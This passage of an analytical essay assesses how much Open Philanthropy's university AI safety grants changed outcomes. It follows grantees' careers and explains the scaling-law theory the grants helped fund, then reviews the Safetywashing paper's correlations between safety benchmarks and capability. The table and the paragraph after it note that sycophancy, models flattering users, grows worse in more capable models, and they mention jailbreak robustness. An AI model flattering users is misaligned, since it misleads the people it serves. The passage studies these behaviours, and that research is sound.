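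A funder may want researchers to do more of their current work rather than take up new questions. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $100,000 for machine-learning security research by Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr, partly because Tramèr was "currently conducting excellent machine learning security work". Such a grant could be fully additional even if Tramèr's subject stayed the same, as long as he would have done less of this work, or taken longer over it, without the money.

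### Where the people went

Open Philanthropy had said in 2017 that it wanted a pipeline of younger researchers. Several careers look like successes:

- Robin Jia, a former doctoral student of Liang's, became a professor at the University of Southern California. Open Philanthropy gave him $320,000 over three years for work on robustness and out-of-distribution generalization "as a means to improve AI safety".
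- Maddison went from fellow in 2018 to grantee in 2020, and co-supervised another fellow, Dami Choi.
- Roger Grosse, who won an award from the 2021 call, has joined Anthropic's Alignment Science team and is still a professor at Toronto.
- Yoshua Bengio and his co-investigators in Montreal received $1.6 million of the $2.4 million in Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017). Bengio later founded LawZero, a nonprofit that now has one of the Alignment Project's awards for designing an AI with as little agency as possible.

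Some fellows have worked at companies that build AI systems. Aidan Gomez, a 2019 fellow, co-founded Cohere, which develops large language models. Maddison has also been a research scientist at DeepMind. A former fellow at an AI company may still do safety research there, so it is hard to judge whom the fellowship helped from the employer alone.

None of these careers is proof that a grant led to it. Open Philanthropy chose fellows partly for their interest in AI's long-term effects, so the fellows were more likely than other students to work on alignment even without a grant. Grosse's skills were valuable to Anthropic regardless of who had paid for his research, and the company could offer him large models to study. Bengio founded LawZero about eight years after the Montreal grant, and in that time AI systems improved enough to alarm many people who had received none of this money.

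The fellowship could provide better evidence because it turned away so many applicants. Open Philanthropy could compare its fellows with the applicants who narrowly missed a place and probably had similar grades and interests. The comparison would still be weak with only 40 fellows. If 20 of them now worked on alignment, compared with 12 of 40 near misses, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

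### The Johns Hopkins grant and scaling laws

The Johns Hopkins grant was only $55,000, but one of its two recipients, Jared Kaplan, had just helped discover one of the most influential scaling laws in machine learning. In January 2020, he and his colleagues reported that a language model's loss falls roughly as N^(−0.076), where N is its number of parameters. At that rate, ten times as many parameters reduce the loss by about 16%, and halving it takes about 9,000 times as many. The improvement is slow but regular, so a developer can use small models to decide whether a much larger one is worth paying for. People worried about AI risk can use the same results to forecast progress, though they can't directly infer from a forecast of loss which abilities a model will have.

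Open Philanthropy's grant came two months later, so it can't have led to this discovery. It did help to pay for attempts to explain it. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a network first reduces its inputs to the features that matter for its task. These features form a space with d dimensions, which the network divides into about N small regions. If each region has width s, then

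N = s^(−d)

Within each region, the network approximates the right answer with a straight-line function, whose error is proportional to s². Squaring the error to get the loss gives s⁴, and since s = N^(−1/d),

L ∝ N^(−4/d)

The exponent α should therefore be about 4/d. Data with more dimensions are harder to divide finely, so the loss falls more slowly.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this on small networks trained to imitate other networks, where they could control the number of dimensions, d, and found a close match. The match was also good for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. For language models, α ≈ 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90 in a version of GPT-2. This didn't refute their theory, which allows d to be larger than 4/α, but they wrote that they would have been more excited by a match. They measured d on data from the training distribution, so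 their theory doesn't predict what a network will do on data from outside it.

Their paper acknowledges partial support from Open Philanthropy, as well as a National Science Foundation physics grant to Kaplan. It came out in April 2020, one month after the Johns Hopkins award, so much of the research was presumably under way before then. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to dataset size and also acknowledged partial support from Open Philanthropy for Kaplan and Sharma. The other three authors worked at Google, where Sharma did part of the research as an intern. Neither paper names a specific Open Philanthropy grant, though the Johns Hopkins award is the obvious candidate.

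Both papers are mainly about performance. Bahri and colleagues wrote that the exponents mattered greatly in deciding whether to scale up a model, and that scaling laws had been a significant motivation for work on the largest models, such as GPT-3. They suggested looking for network designs with better exponents. Neither paper mentions safety in its discussion section. A grant from a programme on AI risk thus helped pay for research whose most obvious users were companies building larger models.

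The grant itself probably did little harm, because developers were already extrapolating scaling laws without knowing why they held. Its benefit for alignment was probably small too, since people forecasting AI progress could use the laws without the explanation.

Kaplan worked on GPT-3 and the programming model Codex at OpenAI, then co-founded Anthropic with Dario Amodei and others. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*, he is now Anthropic's chief science officer and is still an associate professor at Johns Hopkins. He also helped to develop Constitutional AI, a method of training models to follow a written set of principles. Kaplan was already working with Amodei on scaling before the award, so the small grant is not a convincing explanation for either his move into AI safety or his later work building frontier models. Open Philanthropy had also spoken to him about how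 to interest physicists in reducing AI risk, with research grants as one of the ideas. That conversation probably came before the award too, since the summary of it uses the funder's old name, the Open Philanthropy Project.

### Whether safety scores measure safety

Research presented as safety work can still help developers build better models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how often a better safety score reflects only a more capable model. Their method is a larger version of the comparison that the senior author, Dan Hendrycks, proposed with Mazeika in 2022.

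Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined the results into one capability score, using the weighted sum that varied most between models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, reversing scores where needed so that higher always meant safer, and called any correlation below 0.4 low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other.

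| Safety property | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Following human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.787 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.812 |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 0.888 |
| Robustness to questions chosen to fool older models | ANLI | 0.815 |
| Robustness to jailbreaks found with gradients | GCG | −0.284 |
| Calibrated confidence | Brier score | 0.955 (with accuracy) |
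| Calibrated confidence | RMS calibration error | 0.201 (with accuracy) |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −0.668 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.875 |

Around half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Several of them cover subjects that Open Philanthropy paid professors to study, including scalable oversight, robustness and calibrated confidence.

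The choice between the two calibration measures can change which model appears better calibrated. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always answers with 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always answers with 60% confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both have a calibration error of zero. The Brier score, where lower is better, also penalizes uncertainty. For yes-or-no questions, it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. Someone who compared the models by their Brier scores would wrongly conclude that the first was better calibrated, when it was only more accurate.

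This affects how much difference a grant makes, even for research that nobody else would have done. If a safety property improves whenever models become more capable, developers will probably achieve it anyway, and a grant can at most make that happen sooner. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend working on problems that scale doesn't solve. Sycophancy would be one such problem, because it got worse in more capable models.

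The paper's evidence has limits as a criticism of the university grants. It repeats the relabelling objection by listing work framed as safety to appeal to grantmakers as one source of safetywashing, but it has no data on grants. It doesn't cover transparency or anomaly detection because they lack established benchmarks, and most learning theory has no safety benchmark either. The correlations could also have other causes. For example, companies that can afford the most capable models may also spend more on safety training, which would raise both scores. The paper's conclusion that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" goes well beyond what correlations between benchmarks can show.

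*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a later paper (2026), points out that a safety benchmark should measure the potential for harm, so GPT-5 may deserve a worse score than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a later review of research on AI agents, finds that capability and safety improve only partly together. In the research it reviews, safety training made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict. If so, safety research can improve safety beyond what developers would get just by building larger models.

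*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that a single benchmark can support either conclusion. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides whether they were safe. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a common test of knowledge. The share of safe records that a model correctly approved had a correlation of only 0.16, though a model could get a perfect score on that measure by approving everything. With the first nine models, the same correlation had been 0.85. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 chat models isn't much larger. Their highest correlations are probably real, but where they report a value such as 0.2, the true correlation could easily be zero or 0.4.
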